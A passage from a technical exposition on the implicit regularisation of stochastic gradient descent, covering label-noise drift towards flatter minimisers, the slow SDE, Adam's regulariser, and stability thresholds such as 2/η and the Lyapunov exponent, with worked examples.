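For small η this waiting time is about e^(R²/(ηs²)). With R = 0.5, s = 1 and λ = 4.25, it is about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps at η = 0.01 and 3 × 10²¹ at η = 0.005. Halving the learning rate roughly squares the waiting time. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory of small random perturbations gives the same exponential form for much more general landscapes, with R² replaced by the height of the barrier that the iterates must cross.

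The result depends heavily on the tails of the noise. We can see this by setting s = 1 in the same formula for u and varying the distribution of ε.

| Distribution of ε, all with variance 1 | Steps to exit at η = 0.01 | Steps to exit at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law tails, P(\|ε\| > z) proportional to z⁻³ | about 74,000 | about 590,000 |
| Gaussian | more than 10¹⁰ | more than 10²¹ |
| Always +1 or −1 | never | never |

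With power-law tails, a single very large push can carry the iterates out, so the waiting time scales as a power of 1/η, here 1/η³. With ε = ±1, the pull balances the largest possible push at a distance of s/√λ, about 0.49, so u can never reach 0.5. SGD can therefore stay in a bounded region forever even when the noise persists.

If we know only the variance of the noise, we cannot rule out the power-law case, so the supermartingale argument gives a much weaker bound of R²/(η²ν²), or about 590 steps for η = 0.01. We can prove an exponential exit time by applying the same argument to an exponential function of the squared distance, but only if large values of the noise are exponentially rare.

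Even with light tails, the region must be larger than the typical distance from Γ. With N normal directions and one example per step, R² must be well above Nηs²/2. For N = 10,000 and η = 0.01, R must be well above 7s.

The exit must also be across Γ, because the loss barely changes along it. In the running example with η = 0.01 and s = 1, label noise reduces x² − y² by a factor of e in about 10,000 steps, which takes the iterates from (2, 0.5) to around (1.38, 0.72). This is outside the ball of radius 0.5 around their starting point, whereas moving the same distance across the curve would take more than 10¹⁰ steps with Gaussian noise. The time to leave such a ball is of order 1/η², however light the noise's tails are.

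## Where does noise push the iterates along the manifold?

Label noise moves the iterates a substantial distance along Γ in about 1/η² steps. Although the noise averages to zero, the iterates drift steadily towards points where the trace of the Hessian is smaller.

### How zero-mean noise produces a drift

Picture Γ as the floor of a valley. Let t be the position along the floor, u the displacement across it, and h(t) the curvature across the floor at position t. Close to the floor the loss is about

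L ≈ ½h(t)u²

The slope of this loss along the valley is ½h′(t)u², which is zero on the floor and has the same sign on both sides of it. Equal displacements to the left and right therefore push the iterates the same way along the valley, towards smaller h. These pushes add up, while those across the valley cancel on average.

One step of gradient descent changes t by −½ηh′(t)u². Under label noise of variance s², u² averages about ηs²/2 in the long run, as calculated in the previous section. The average movement along the valley is therefore −¼η²s²h′(t) per step.

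With many normal directions, we expand the gradient around a point θ* of Γ. For a small displacement u,

∇L(θ* + u) ≈ Hu + ½∇³L[u, u]

where H is the Hessian at θ* and ∇³L is the array of third derivatives, applied here to u twice. The first term averages to zero. If u has covariance ηC, the second averages to ½η∇³L[C]. Under label noise the fluctuations have the same size in every normal direction, so C is s²/2 times the projection onto those directions. The part of ∇³L[C] that runs along Γ is then s²/2 times the gradient of the trace along Γ, written ∇_Γ tr H. The tangent directions add nothing to this gradient because their curvature is zero everywhere on Γ.

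Multiplying by the learning rate gives the average movement per step:

−(η²s²/4) ∇_Γ tr H

If one unit of rescaled time is 1/η² steps, the drift per unit of time is s²/4 times the trace gradient. Averaging over B examples per step divides the drift by B.

The constant is one quarter, as given by the formal result of Li, Wang and Arora and by *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021). The informal introduction by Li, Wang and Arora gives one half because it takes the variance across Γ to be η instead of η/2.

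The drift is much smaller than the noise. In the running example at (2, 0.5), with η = 0.01 and s = 1, a single step is about 0.02 long and the average movement along the curve is about 0.00009. The drift also requires the curvature to change along Γ. A model that is linear in its parameters has the same curvature everywhere, so label noise produces no drift.

### The running example, worked exactly

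We can check the constant in the two-parameter example without approximation. Each step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r = 1 + ε − xy is the current error. The step adds 2ηrxy + η²r²y² to x² and 2ηrxy + η²r²x² to y², so the 2ηrxy terms cancel in the difference.

Positive and negative errors r both shrink the imbalance without changing its sign, unless η|r| exceeds 1.

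With η = 0.01 and ε = ±1, r² averages slightly more than 1. The imbalance therefore shrinks by about 0.01% per step and halves in about 6,900 steps. The iterates fluctuate around the following points on the curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the direction across the curve.

| Steps | x² − y² | Point on the curve | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
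| 6,900 | 1.88 | (1.52, 0.66) | 2.74 |
| 13,900 | 0.94 | (1.25, 0.80) | 2.21 |
| 20,800 | 0.47 | (1.12, 0.89) | 2.05 |

The drift formula predicts the same rate. The trace is x² + y², and descending one quarter of its gradient along the curve shrinks the imbalance x² − y² by a factor of 1 − η²s² per step. With one half in place of one quarter, the imbalance would halve in about 3,500 steps, which contradicts the exact identity.

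### The first η⁻¹·⁶ steps

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to prove that this drift exists in general networks. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a random motion with a steady pull back to its centre, like the motion of u across the valley. The paper's regulariser is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. On Γ it equals the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant.

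Their theorem divides the points of Γ by whether the regulariser's gradient along Γ is zero. Suppose training starts within η^0.5 of a point θ* on Γ and runs for η^−1.6 steps.

- If the gradient at θ* is not zero, the iterates end at least a constant times η^0.4 away, and the regulariser falls by an amount of order η^0.4.
- If the gradient is zero, the iterates stay within η^0.44 of θ* throughout.

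Both statements hold except with a probability that is exponentially small in some power of 1/η. The exponents follow from the speed of the drift, because a velocity of order η² per step gives a distance of order η^0.4 over η^−1.6 steps. For small η, this distance is larger than the fluctuations across Γ, which are of order η^0.5.

Blanc and colleagues expand the update to third order around θ*, which is accurate only near θ*. They control the error with a bootstrap argument. As long as the iterates stay within a distance of θ* slightly smaller than η^0.25, their displacement in each normal direction is at most about η^0.5, plus a decaying contribution from the starting point.

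The theorem covers only a small part of the iterates' movement along the manifold. With η = 10⁻⁴, η^−1.6 is about 2.5 million steps, and the guaranteed movement is of order 0.025. The drift needs about 100 million steps to move the iterates a distance of order 1. As η tends to zero, so does the movement that the theorem describes.

In their experiments the drift lasted much longer. They trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error quickly approached zero with or without label noise. The test error then levelled off at a large value without label noise, but with it kept falling to zero on a timescale proportional to 1/η², as expected from the drift.

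Blanc and colleagues also point out that label noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset with two copies of each example, one with its target raised by δ and the other with it lowered by δ. No network can fit both copies, so the gradient noise never vanishes. They suggest that ordinary SGD may behave similarly on data that are hard to fit, but do not prove it.

### Joining local phases together

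The first proof cannot be extended directly by repeating it from a new reference point each time the iterates have moved. Its learning rate and number of steps depend on the ratio between the largest and smallest positive curvatures, and that ratio can grow as training moves along Γ.

Damian and colleagues solved this problem by comparing the noisy iterates with ordinary gradient descent on a regularised loss:

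L(θ) + (ηs²/B) R(θ), where R(θ) = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2)

The hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small η, R is close to ¼ tr H, which is the regulariser found above.

Within one phase, each iterate is the sum of a point on the regularised path, a fluctuation with mean zero, and a small error. The error is at most one eighth of the movement the phase allows. The fluctuation does not have time to settle in directions with very little curvature, but the proof shows that those directions contribute little to the error.

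The next phase starts its regularised path from the current iterate minus its fluctuation, not from the end of the previous path, which prevents the small errors from accumulating. The fluctuation continues from its current value instead of restarting at zero, so the same analysis applies around each new reference point. Each phase lowers the regularised loss by at least a fixed amount, unless the iterates are already close to a nearly stationary point. The total decrease is bounded, so after enough phases the iterates must come close to such a point.

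If the PL inequality holds near Γ, a phase lasts about η^−1.5 steps at a fixed batch size, and about 1/η phases are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The total, about η^−2.5 steps, is longer than the timescale of the drift. The theorem guarantees only that some iterate in this time comes close to a nearly stationary point. It does not determine which path the iterates take or ensure that they stay near the point afterwards.

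The logarithm in R also describes what happens when η is not small. The derivative of R with respect to an eigenvalue h is

1/(4(1 − ηh/2))

so an eigenvalue close to 2/η receives much more weight than a small one. At ηh = 1.8 the weight is ten times the one quarter that applies to small eigenvalues. As the largest eigenvalue approaches 2/η, R behaves less like the trace and more like the sharpness. The theorem requires η to stay a fixed margin below 2 divided by the sharpness.

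The running example has the same correction. The error r includes the gap 1 − xy as well as the label noise. With the stationary variance from the previous section, the average of r² is s²/(1 − ηh/2), where h = x² + y². At (2, 0.5) with η = 0.01, this is only 2% more than s².

Damian and colleagues extend the result to classification, where label noise means flipping labels at random. Flipping also gives the loss a finite minimiser, which cross-entropy otherwise lacks. With two classes, the logistic loss and one label in five flipped, the average loss on an example is smallest when the network's output in favour of the correct class is log 4, about 1.39, and rises if the network becomes more confident.

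They tested the drift on a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, a batch size of 256 and a label-flipping probability of 0.2. Training began from two networks that already classified every training image correctly but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. With label noise, the trace of the Hessian fell as predicted and test accuracy rose. The first network matched the test accuracy of SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. These results are medians of three runs, and the theory does not strictly cover ReLU networks such as this one.

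### Following the iterates for η⁻² steps

Li, Wang and Arora went further and found the limit of the whole path over T/η² steps, for any fixed T. They begin with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a differential equation with continuous random pushes. In rescaled time, the SDE that approximates SGD is

dX = −(1/η)∇L(X) dt + σ(X) dW

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and σσᵀ is the covariance Σ of the gradient noise. As η shrinks, the pull towards Γ becomes infinitely strong, so X itself is difficult to follow.

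They therefore follow a projection of X onto Γ. The gradient-flow projection Φ sends a point near Γ to the point of Γ that gradient flow would reach from it. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, gives

dΦ(X) = −(1/η)∂Φ∇L dt + ∂Φσ dW + ½∂²Φ[Σ] dt

where ∂Φ and ∂²Φ contain the first and second derivatives of Φ. The last term appears because the squares of random pushes do not average to zero.

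The first term is exactly zero because −∂Φ∇L is the rate at which Φ changes along gradient flow, and Φ maps every point on a flow path to the same endpoint. For most other projections, this term would diverge as η tends to zero. Projecting to the nearest point of Γ would leave a remainder that depends on the fast fluctuations, which the proof would then have to average.

In the running example, gradient flow keeps the imbalance x² − y² constant, so Φ sends each point to the point on the hyperbola with the same imbalance. The exact identity therefore describes how the projected iterate moves.

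It also shows where the term ½∂²Φ[Σ] comes from. From (2, 0.5), a push of (0.05, 0.2), perpendicular to the curve, leads to (2.05, 0.7), and the opposite push leads to (1.95, 0.3). Both points have an imbalance of 3.7125, compared with 3.75 at the start, so gradient flow takes both to about (1.991, 0.502). The two pushes sum to zero, but after either one, gradient flow ends at a slightly flatter point than (2, 0.5).

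Katzenberger's theorem (1991) makes this argument rigorous. It applies to random processes that are pulled towards a manifold. In the limit where the pull becomes infinitely strong, the process stays on the manifold and follows the equation above without its first term. The theorem allows small jumps, so it applies directly to the discrete steps of SGD.

If training begins away from Γ, the limit jumps onto Γ at once, because the initial descent takes roughly 1/η steps, which is negligible on the scale of 1/η² steps. The theorem removes this jump by subtracting from the iterates the gradient-flow path that begins at the same point, then adding that path's endpoint.

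Li, Wang and Arora calculate the derivatives of Φ in terms of the loss, which Katzenberger's theorem does not do. On Γ, for example, ∂Φ is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space.

**Leaving a compact set.** Katzenberger's theorem applies to the process only until it leaves a compact set K. Convergence also requires the exit times to converge as η shrinks. They may not, because the limiting path can touch the boundary of K without crossing it while nearby SGD paths cross. It is difficult to check that the exit times converge for SGD.

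Li, Wang and Arora replace it with a condition on the limiting process alone. Suppose this process leaves K before time T with probability δ. Then, for small enough η, one can pair SGD paths with limiting paths so that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the two stay as close as desired up to their exits from K.

If the limiting process never leaves the region where Φ is defined, we can make δ as small as we like by enlarging K. The proof then uses a slightly larger set K′ to control when SGD exits. If SGD left K′ while the limiting process was still inside K, the two would be at least a fixed distance apart, which the pairing makes unlikely. Projected SGD therefore converges in distribution to the limiting process.

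This makes a non-compact Γ manageable. In the running example, the limit under label noise is deterministic and moves along the hyperbola from its starting point towards (1, 1). A slightly longer piece of the hyperbola contains the whole path, so K only has to surround that piece.

The theorem gives no error bound for a particular learning rate, and the limit can describe training poorly when some curvatures are small. Fluctuations along a direction with curvature h take about 1/(ηh) steps to settle, which is less than 1/η² steps only if h is larger than η. With η = 0.01, fluctuations along directions with curvature well below 0.01 do not settle within 1/η² = 10,000 steps. The median bulk eigenvalue reported earlier for a trained ResNet-50, 0.0134, is close to this threshold.

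### The slow SDE for general noise

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, named the limiting equation the slow SDE, because one step of SGD corresponds to only η² of its time instead of the usual η. For a batch size of B, it is

dζ = P( B^(−1/2) Σ_T^(1/2) dW − (1/2B) ∇³L[C] dt )

Here ζ is a point on Γ, and Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise from one example. The operation P projects each infinitesimal step so that ζ stays on Γ.

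The first term, diffusion, contains Σ_T, the part of the noise that points along Γ, and produces a random walk. Label noise has no such part because it always pushes along the gradients of the network's outputs, which are normal to Γ.

The second term is the drift. To find C, we write the rest of the noise covariance in the eigenvectors of the Hessian and divide its (i, j) entry by hᵢ + hⱼ, the sum of the two eigenvalues, at least one of which must be positive. For two normal directions, this gives the long-run covariance of the fluctuations at batch size one, divided by η. For label noise, the normal part of Σ is s²H, so every diagonal entry becomes s²hᵢ/(2hᵢ) = s²/2, and the drift is again one quarter of the trace gradient.

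The quantity that the drift reduces depends on the noise. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, Li, Wang and Arora find that the iterates follow a random walk on Γ, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues. Halving any of these eigenvalues lowers the sum by the same amount, whereas halving a tiny one hardly changes the trace.

Shalova and colleagues use Katzenberger's theorem to study other kinds of noise, including dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and DropConnect, which does the same to individual weights. *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise* (2026) finds that symmetry can cause an extra drift when noise is stronger in some directions than in others. This drift is towards points whose orbit, the set of equivalent points that the symmetry generates from them, has a small volume.

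### Why the drift is only a semi-gradient

The drift resembles gradient descent on ⟨H, C⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of H and C. Both matrices depend on the position ζ, but the drift contains only the derivative of H, so Gu and colleagues call it a semi-gradient, a gradient calculated as if C were fixed.

For label noise the distinction disappears, because C is the same multiple of the projection onto the normal directions at every point. In general, ⟨H, C⟩ need not decrease along the path, and there may be no function that does.

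Damian and colleagues give an example with six parameters, x, y and z₁ to z₄, in which mini-batch SGD moves in circles. One part of the loss keeps (x, y) near the circle x² + y² = 1. The gradient noise doesn't vanish there because the data include pairs of examples that cannot both be fitted. At (1, 0), only z₁ fluctuates strongly, because the loss keeps the other three z coordinates near zero. The curvature in the z₁ direction is proportional to (1 − x)² + 2(1 − y)², so the drift lowers it by increasing y. At (0, 1), a different z coordinate fluctuates, and this pushes x down.

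In the simulation, (x, y) kept moving anticlockwise around the circle. No function can decrease all the way around a circle and return to its starting value, so no fixed regulariser can describe this drift. The claim that SGD noise favours flat minimisers therefore needs a condition on the noise.

### An error bound, and the effect of averaging and momentum

Gu and colleagues also proved the first bound on the slow SDE's error at a given learning rate. They combine many steps into one giant step, calculate the mean and covariance of the movement over that step, and compare these with the SDE's. For any sufficiently smooth function of the projected iterate, the averages under SGD and the SDE differ by at most order η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors, throughout T/η² steps.

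This rate is slow, because making the bound ten times smaller requires making η 10,000 times smaller and taking 10⁸ times as many steps. The proof also assumes that Γ is compact, which excludes the hyperbola and the networks for which Wojtowytsch showed that Γ cannot be compact.

The paper is mainly about local SGD, in which K workers train separate copies of a network and average their parameters every H steps (H here is not the Hessian). Each worker sees a smaller batch than in ordinary SGD with the same total batch size, so it fluctuates more widely across Γ. The drift depends on the squared fluctuations of the individual workers, so it is stronger than in SGD. Averaging cancels much of the random movement along Γ, so the diffusion is the same as for SGD.

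The drift approaches K times its usual strength as ηH grows. For label noise in the running example at (2, 0.5), the drift is about seven times its usual strength with η = 0.01, K = 8 workers and H = 100 steps between averages. The gain is limited in practice because, as ηH grows, the iterates move further from Γ between averages and the slow SDE becomes less accurate.

Momentum changes how fast the iterates drift per step, but not the direction of the drift. In its usual form, momentum with parameter β adds β times the previous step to the current one, so each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − β) times its length. Damian and colleagues find that this multiplies the strength of the regulariser by 1/(1 − β), which is ten for the common choice β = 0.9. Increasing the learning rate of plain SGD by the same factor would have the same effect. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for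 Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) shows that SGD with and without momentum follow the same slow SDE once their effective learning rates match.

### What Adam's drift reduces

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, which we write as mᵢ and vᵢ. It changes parameter i by −ηmᵢ/√vᵢ, apart from a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. Li, Wen and Lyu prove that under label noise, Adam drifts towards smaller values of

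tr(Diag(H)^½) = Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ

where H is again the Hessian and Diag(H) keeps only its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ. SGD reduces the sum of the Hᵢᵢ themselves.

The square root comes from Adam's division by √vᵢ. On Γ, with a batch size of one, the squared gradient of parameter i averages s²Hᵢᵢ. Once vᵢ has settled at this value, Adam behaves like SGD with a separate learning rate of η/(s√Hᵢᵢ) for each parameter. Rescaling the parameters turns this into SGD with a single learning rate, whose drift lowers the trace of the rescaled Hessian. That trace is the sum of Hᵢᵢ/(s√Hᵢᵢ), but the drift follows its gradient with the denominators held fixed. With a fixed denominator, the gradient of Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ is 2∇√Hᵢᵢ, so in this case the semi-gradient is, up to a constant factor, the true gradient of Σ√Hᵢᵢ.

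With only one constraint, √Hᵢᵢ is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to parameter i. SGD reduces the sum of the squared derivatives, while Adam reduces the sum of their absolute values. Suppose two points of Γ have derivatives (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both have a sum of squares of 25, but their sums of absolute values are 7 and 5, so only Adam's regulariser differs between them.

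In the running example, SGD's regulariser is x² + y² and Adam's is |x| + |y|. Both are smallest at (1, 1) on the positive branch of the hyperbola, so SGD and Adam move to the same point. They differ in an example from Li, Wen and Lyu, where the minimisers form an ellipse tilted relative to the axes. SGD moved to one of the ellipse's two flattest points, while Adam settled where one parameter was closer to zero. This difference can help Adam find sparse solutions.

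The slow SDE for Adam has a second equation, which describes how the vᵢ change. The proof assumes that 1 − β₂ = cη², where β₂ is the fraction of the old vᵢ that Adam keeps at each step and c is a constant. Each vᵢ then changes at about the same rate as the position on Γ, so both equations matter in the limit. If β₂ is much further from 1, vᵢ changes too fast for the proof to apply, and if β₂ is much closer to 1, vᵢ hardly changes over 1/η² steps.

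Common settings fit this assumption poorly. With η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, c would have to be 1,000. The running average adapts in about 1,000 steps, while the drift takes about a million.

Because the vᵢ change the direction of each step, Φ no longer removes the diverging term. Li, Wen and Lyu replace Φ with the endpoint of a flow that uses Adam's current rescaling of the gradient, so the projection changes during training. The error in averages of smooth functions is again at most of order η^0.25, up to logarithms, over T/η² steps. Like the proof for local SGD, this one requires Γ to be compact.

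They also had to prove that Adam reaches the neighbourhood of Γ, because Adam can fail to converge even on some simple convex problems. Earlier convergence results mostly bounded an average of gradient norms over the run, which does not guarantee that any particular iterate is close to Γ. Assuming the PL inequality and bounded gradients, they show that after about (1/η) log(1/η) steps the excess loss is of order η, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The slow SDE describes the motion from there.

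Their framework also covers other optimisers that rescale the gradient. RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradient, has the same regulariser as Adam. For Shampoo, which rescales whole matrices of parameters, they could not write a regulariser in a simple form.

### Which valley does the drift act in?

These results describe movement along a manifold that training has already reached. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that much of the preference for flatness arises earlier. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved it at many points, and continued from each with full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise. Each continuation descended into the nearest valley.

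Continuations from later points ended at flatter minimisers with lower test loss. Flatness here means the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues, not the sharpness or the trace. Continuations from after a certain time, called the freezing time, all ended at similar solutions, judged by which test images they misclassified. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches delayed freezing and led to flatter final solutions.

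Yang and colleagues interpret this as SGD hopping between separate valleys until the barriers become too high for the noise to carry it over. They found such barriers on the interpolation paths between final solutions. However, the mode-connectivity experiments described earlier often found another low-loss path between two solutions, so the valleys may be parts of one connected Γ. Either way, the noise moved the network towards flatter regions while the loss was still falling, before the slow SDE applies.

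## Which minimisers can hold the iterates at a given learning rate?

Most of the drift results assume that η is small enough for the iterates to return to Γ wherever they are along it. At a fixed learning rate, this is true on only part of Γ. Near the sharper points, gradient descent moves away from Γ no matter how close to it the run starts.

### The 2/η threshold

Let u be a small displacement from a point θ* of Γ. To first order, the gradient at θ* + u is Hu, where H is the Hessian at θ*, so one step of gradient descent turns u into (I − ηH)u. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ.

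Tangent directions have λ = 0 and multiplier 1, so a displacement along Γ stays as it is. In a normal direction the outcome depends on the curvature:

- If λ is below 1/η, the iterate moves closer to Γ and stays on the same side.
- If λ is between 1/η and 2/η, it overshoots to the other side but ends up closer than before.
- If λ is above 2/η, it overshoots and ends up further away.

Every normal displacement shrinks only if the sharpness, which is the largest normal curvature, is below 2/η. The same threshold appears under label noise, where the stationary variance in a normal direction with curvature λ is ηs²/(2 − ηλ), which grows without limit as λ approaches 2/η.

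For an isolated minimum, the threshold determines how small the learning rate must be. Chemnitz and colleagues point out that on a manifold of minimisers, it is more natural to fix the learning rate and treat the threshold as a condition on the minimiser.

### What stability means on a manifold

A fixed point is usually called asymptotically stable if every run that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. No point of Γ is asymptotically stable in this sense, because nearby points on Γ are also fixed points, so a run that starts at one of them stays there.

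Weakening the requirement to convergence from a set of starting points with positive volume doesn't help. In the running example, L = ½(1 − xy)², each step multiplies x² − y² by a factor that is positive close to (1, 1) and tends quickly to 1. Only runs that start on the line y = x, which has zero area, therefore converge to exactly (1, 1).

Chemnitz and colleagues therefore allow the run to end near θ*. They call θ* stable if, for every patch of Γ around θ*, however small, gradient descent converges to some point in the patch from a set of starting points with positive volume. If the random starting distribution has positive density everywhere, training then has a positive probability of ending within any given distance of θ*. An unstable point has some patch around it in which training has zero probability of ending.

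Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove that θ* is stable in this sense if its sharpness is below 2/η and unstable if it is above. They assume that the N equations are independent everywhere on Γ, and that no step of the algorithm maps a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. Without the second assumption, a region of starting points might land exactly on an unstable part of Γ and stay there. The theorem does not cover points with sharpness exactly 2/η.

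The proof of the stable half uses coordinates in which Γ is flat. At each step, the distance w from Γ is multiplied by at most some γ < 1, and the movement along Γ is at most a small constant δ times w. A run that starts at distance w₀ therefore moves at most δw₀/(1 − γ) along Γ in total, so it converges to a point near θ*. For the unstable half, the proof shows that the starting points from which a run never leaves a small neighbourhood lie on a surface of lower dimension. That surface has zero volume, and the assumption about squashing ensures that a run has zero probability of landing on it later.

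### An escape, step by step

With η = ½, the threshold is 4. On each branch of the hyperbola, the sharpness x² + y² is below 4 only where |x| is between 0.52 and 1.93. At (2.5, 0.4), the sharpness is 6.41 and the multiplier is about −2.2. In the earlier run from (2.5, 0.41), the gap 1 − xy should therefore change sign and grow 2.2-fold at each step.

| Step | x | y | 1 − xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.500 | 0.410 | −0.025 |
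| 1 | 2.495 | 0.379 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 2.505 | 0.447 | −0.121 |
| 3 | 2.478 | 0.296 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 2.518 | 0.626 | −0.577 |
| 5 | 2.337 | −0.100 | 1.234 |
| 6 | 2.275 | 1.342 | −2.052 |
| 7 | 0.899 | −0.993 | 1.893 |
| 8 | −0.042 | −0.143 | 0.994 |
| 12 | −0.439 | −0.446 | 0.804 |
| 15 | −0.949 | −0.951 | 0.098 |
| 17 | −0.999 | −1.001 | 0.00004 |

The linear prediction is accurate for about five steps. By step 6 the loss is more than 6,000 times its starting value. At step 8 the iterate is 0.15 from the origin, which is a saddle point, and it then moves out to the other branch. It settles near (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2 and the multiplier is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, so the last few steps converge fast.

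(Chemnitz and colleagues print this loss without the factor ½. The sharpness would then be 2(x² + y²), which is at least 4 everywhere on the curve, and the stable stretches in their plot would not exist.)

We can predict from the threshold that the iterates leave, but not where they go. If we start at (2.5, 0.42) instead, they leave in the same way but settle near (0.96, 1.04), on the original branch. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies this sensitivity to the starting point in matrix factorisation, and our running example is the simplest case. Near the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges, a tiny change in the starting point can change which minimiser it reaches, and the set of starting points from which it converges has a fractal boundary. To explain why such runs return to Γ at all, we need to consider the loss beyond the linear approximation.

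In real networks, gradient descent ends at a sharpness below the threshold, and often only just below it. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a small VGG network on 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. They used squared error and trained both networks until the loss was below 10⁻⁴. The table gives the sharpness at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

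| Learning rate | 2/η | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

### When each step has a different multiplier

Interpolating points are also fixed points of mini-batch SGD without label noise, but each example has its own Hessian, so the multiplier changes at random from step to step.

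Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with one parameter and two training examples. The average loss has two minima, at 0 and at 1, both with curvature 2. Each example's loss has curvature 2 at 0, but at 1 the two curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7, gradient descent has multiplier −0.4 at both minima and converges to either. SGD also has multiplier −0.4 at 0, but at 1 its multiplier is 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it samples. In their simulations, SGD runs that started close to 1 always left it and ended at 0.

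One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.86 × 1.66 = 1.43, so a typical pair of steps increases it by 43%. After n steps, the distance is the starting distance times a product of n random factors. The logarithm of this product is a sum of n terms, so by the law of large numbers its average per step tends to the mean of log|multiplier|. This mean is the Lyapunov exponent, Λ. Here it is ½(log 0.86 + log 1.66), or about 0.18. Small displacements eventually grow exponentially if Λ is positive and shrink if it is negative.

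With several normal directions the multipliers are matrices I − ηHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the i-th example's loss. The order of multiplication now matters, so we cannot simply average logarithms. The exponent is instead the limit

Λ = lim (1/n) log‖(I − ηH_{iₙ}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{i₁})‖

where i₁, …, iₙ are the examples that SGD draws, and the norm measures the largest stretch of any normal displacement. The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem guarantees that this limit exists and is the same for almost every random sequence of examples. We have to leave out the tangent directions because their multiplier is always 1, so with them Λ could never be negative. For full-batch gradient descent, Λ is the logarithm of the largest |1 − ηλ| over the normal directions, and it is negative exactly when the sharpness is below 2/η.

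### The theorem of Chemnitz and Engel

Chemnitz and Engel prove that the sign of Λ plays the same role for SGD as the threshold does for gradient descent. If Λ is negative at a regular minimiser θ*, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point of Γ as close to θ* as we like. If Λ is positive, some patch of Γ around θ* has zero probability of containing the limit. A minimiser is regular if it meets two conditions:

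- No example's output has a gradient whose squared length is exactly 1/η or 2/η. At 1/η, a step on that example would wipe out the displacement along its gradient completely. At 2/η, it would reverse the displacement without changing its length.
- The examples do not split into two groups such that every gradient in one group is perpendicular to every gradient in the other. If they did, the groups would not interact, and each would have its own growth rate.

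Almost every set of gradients meets both conditions.

The stable case is harder to prove than it was for gradient descent, because an unlucky sequence of examples can push the iterates away from Γ for a while even when Λ is negative. After n steps, the distance from Γ is at most Cγⁿ times the starting distance, with γ < 1, but C is random and can be arbitrarily large. How close a run must start therefore depends on which examples SGD later draws. The proof needs only that C is finite with probability one. Almost every run then has some starting region from which it converges, so the overall probability of convergence is positive.

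The proof of the unstable half reverses the supermartingale argument that kept noisy iterates close to Γ. It replaces the squared distance with a quantity that behaves like a small negative power of the distance, so it is huge close to Γ. When Λ is positive, this quantity shrinks on average at each step.

In the example of Wu and colleagues, we can use 1/distance, where distance is measured from the minimum at 1. Each step near that minimum multiplies 1/distance by an average of ½(1/0.86 + 1/1.66) = 0.883. While the run is within 0.4 of the minimum, 1/distance is at least 2.5. If the run starts 10⁻⁵ away, the probability that it stays within 0.4 for n steps is therefore at most 40,000 × 0.883ⁿ, which is about 0.03% for 150 steps.

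The theorem covers networks with one output, a loss like squared error, and one example per step. Chemnitz and Engel expect it to extend to larger batches once the definition of a regular minimiser is adapted. The theorem does not extend easily to cross-entropy, for which Γ is empty. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) arrives at the same criterion, showing that SGD is stable in probability at a point exactly when the Lyapunov exponent there is negative.

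### Mean-square stability

Wu and colleagues use a different test. They call a minimiser stable if the average squared displacement under the linearised steps never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. With one normal direction, each step multiplies this average by the mean of the squared multiplier, so the condition is

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

where a is the average curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. They call s the non-uniformity. Gradient descent needs only the first term to be at most 1, so SGD faces a stricter condition whenever the examples disagree about the curvature. At the minimum at 1 in their example, a = 2, s = 1.8 and the left-hand side is 1.75, so the point is unstable by this test as well.

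If the mean squared displacement shrinks exponentially, then Λ is negative, because the mean of log|multiplier| is at most half the logarithm of the mean squared multiplier. The converse is false. Chemnitz and Engel give the example of a multiplier that is ⅓ or 2 with equal probability. Its mean logarithm is ½ log(⅔), about −0.20, so Λ is negative, but its mean square is 37/18, about 2.06, so the mean squared displacement grows.

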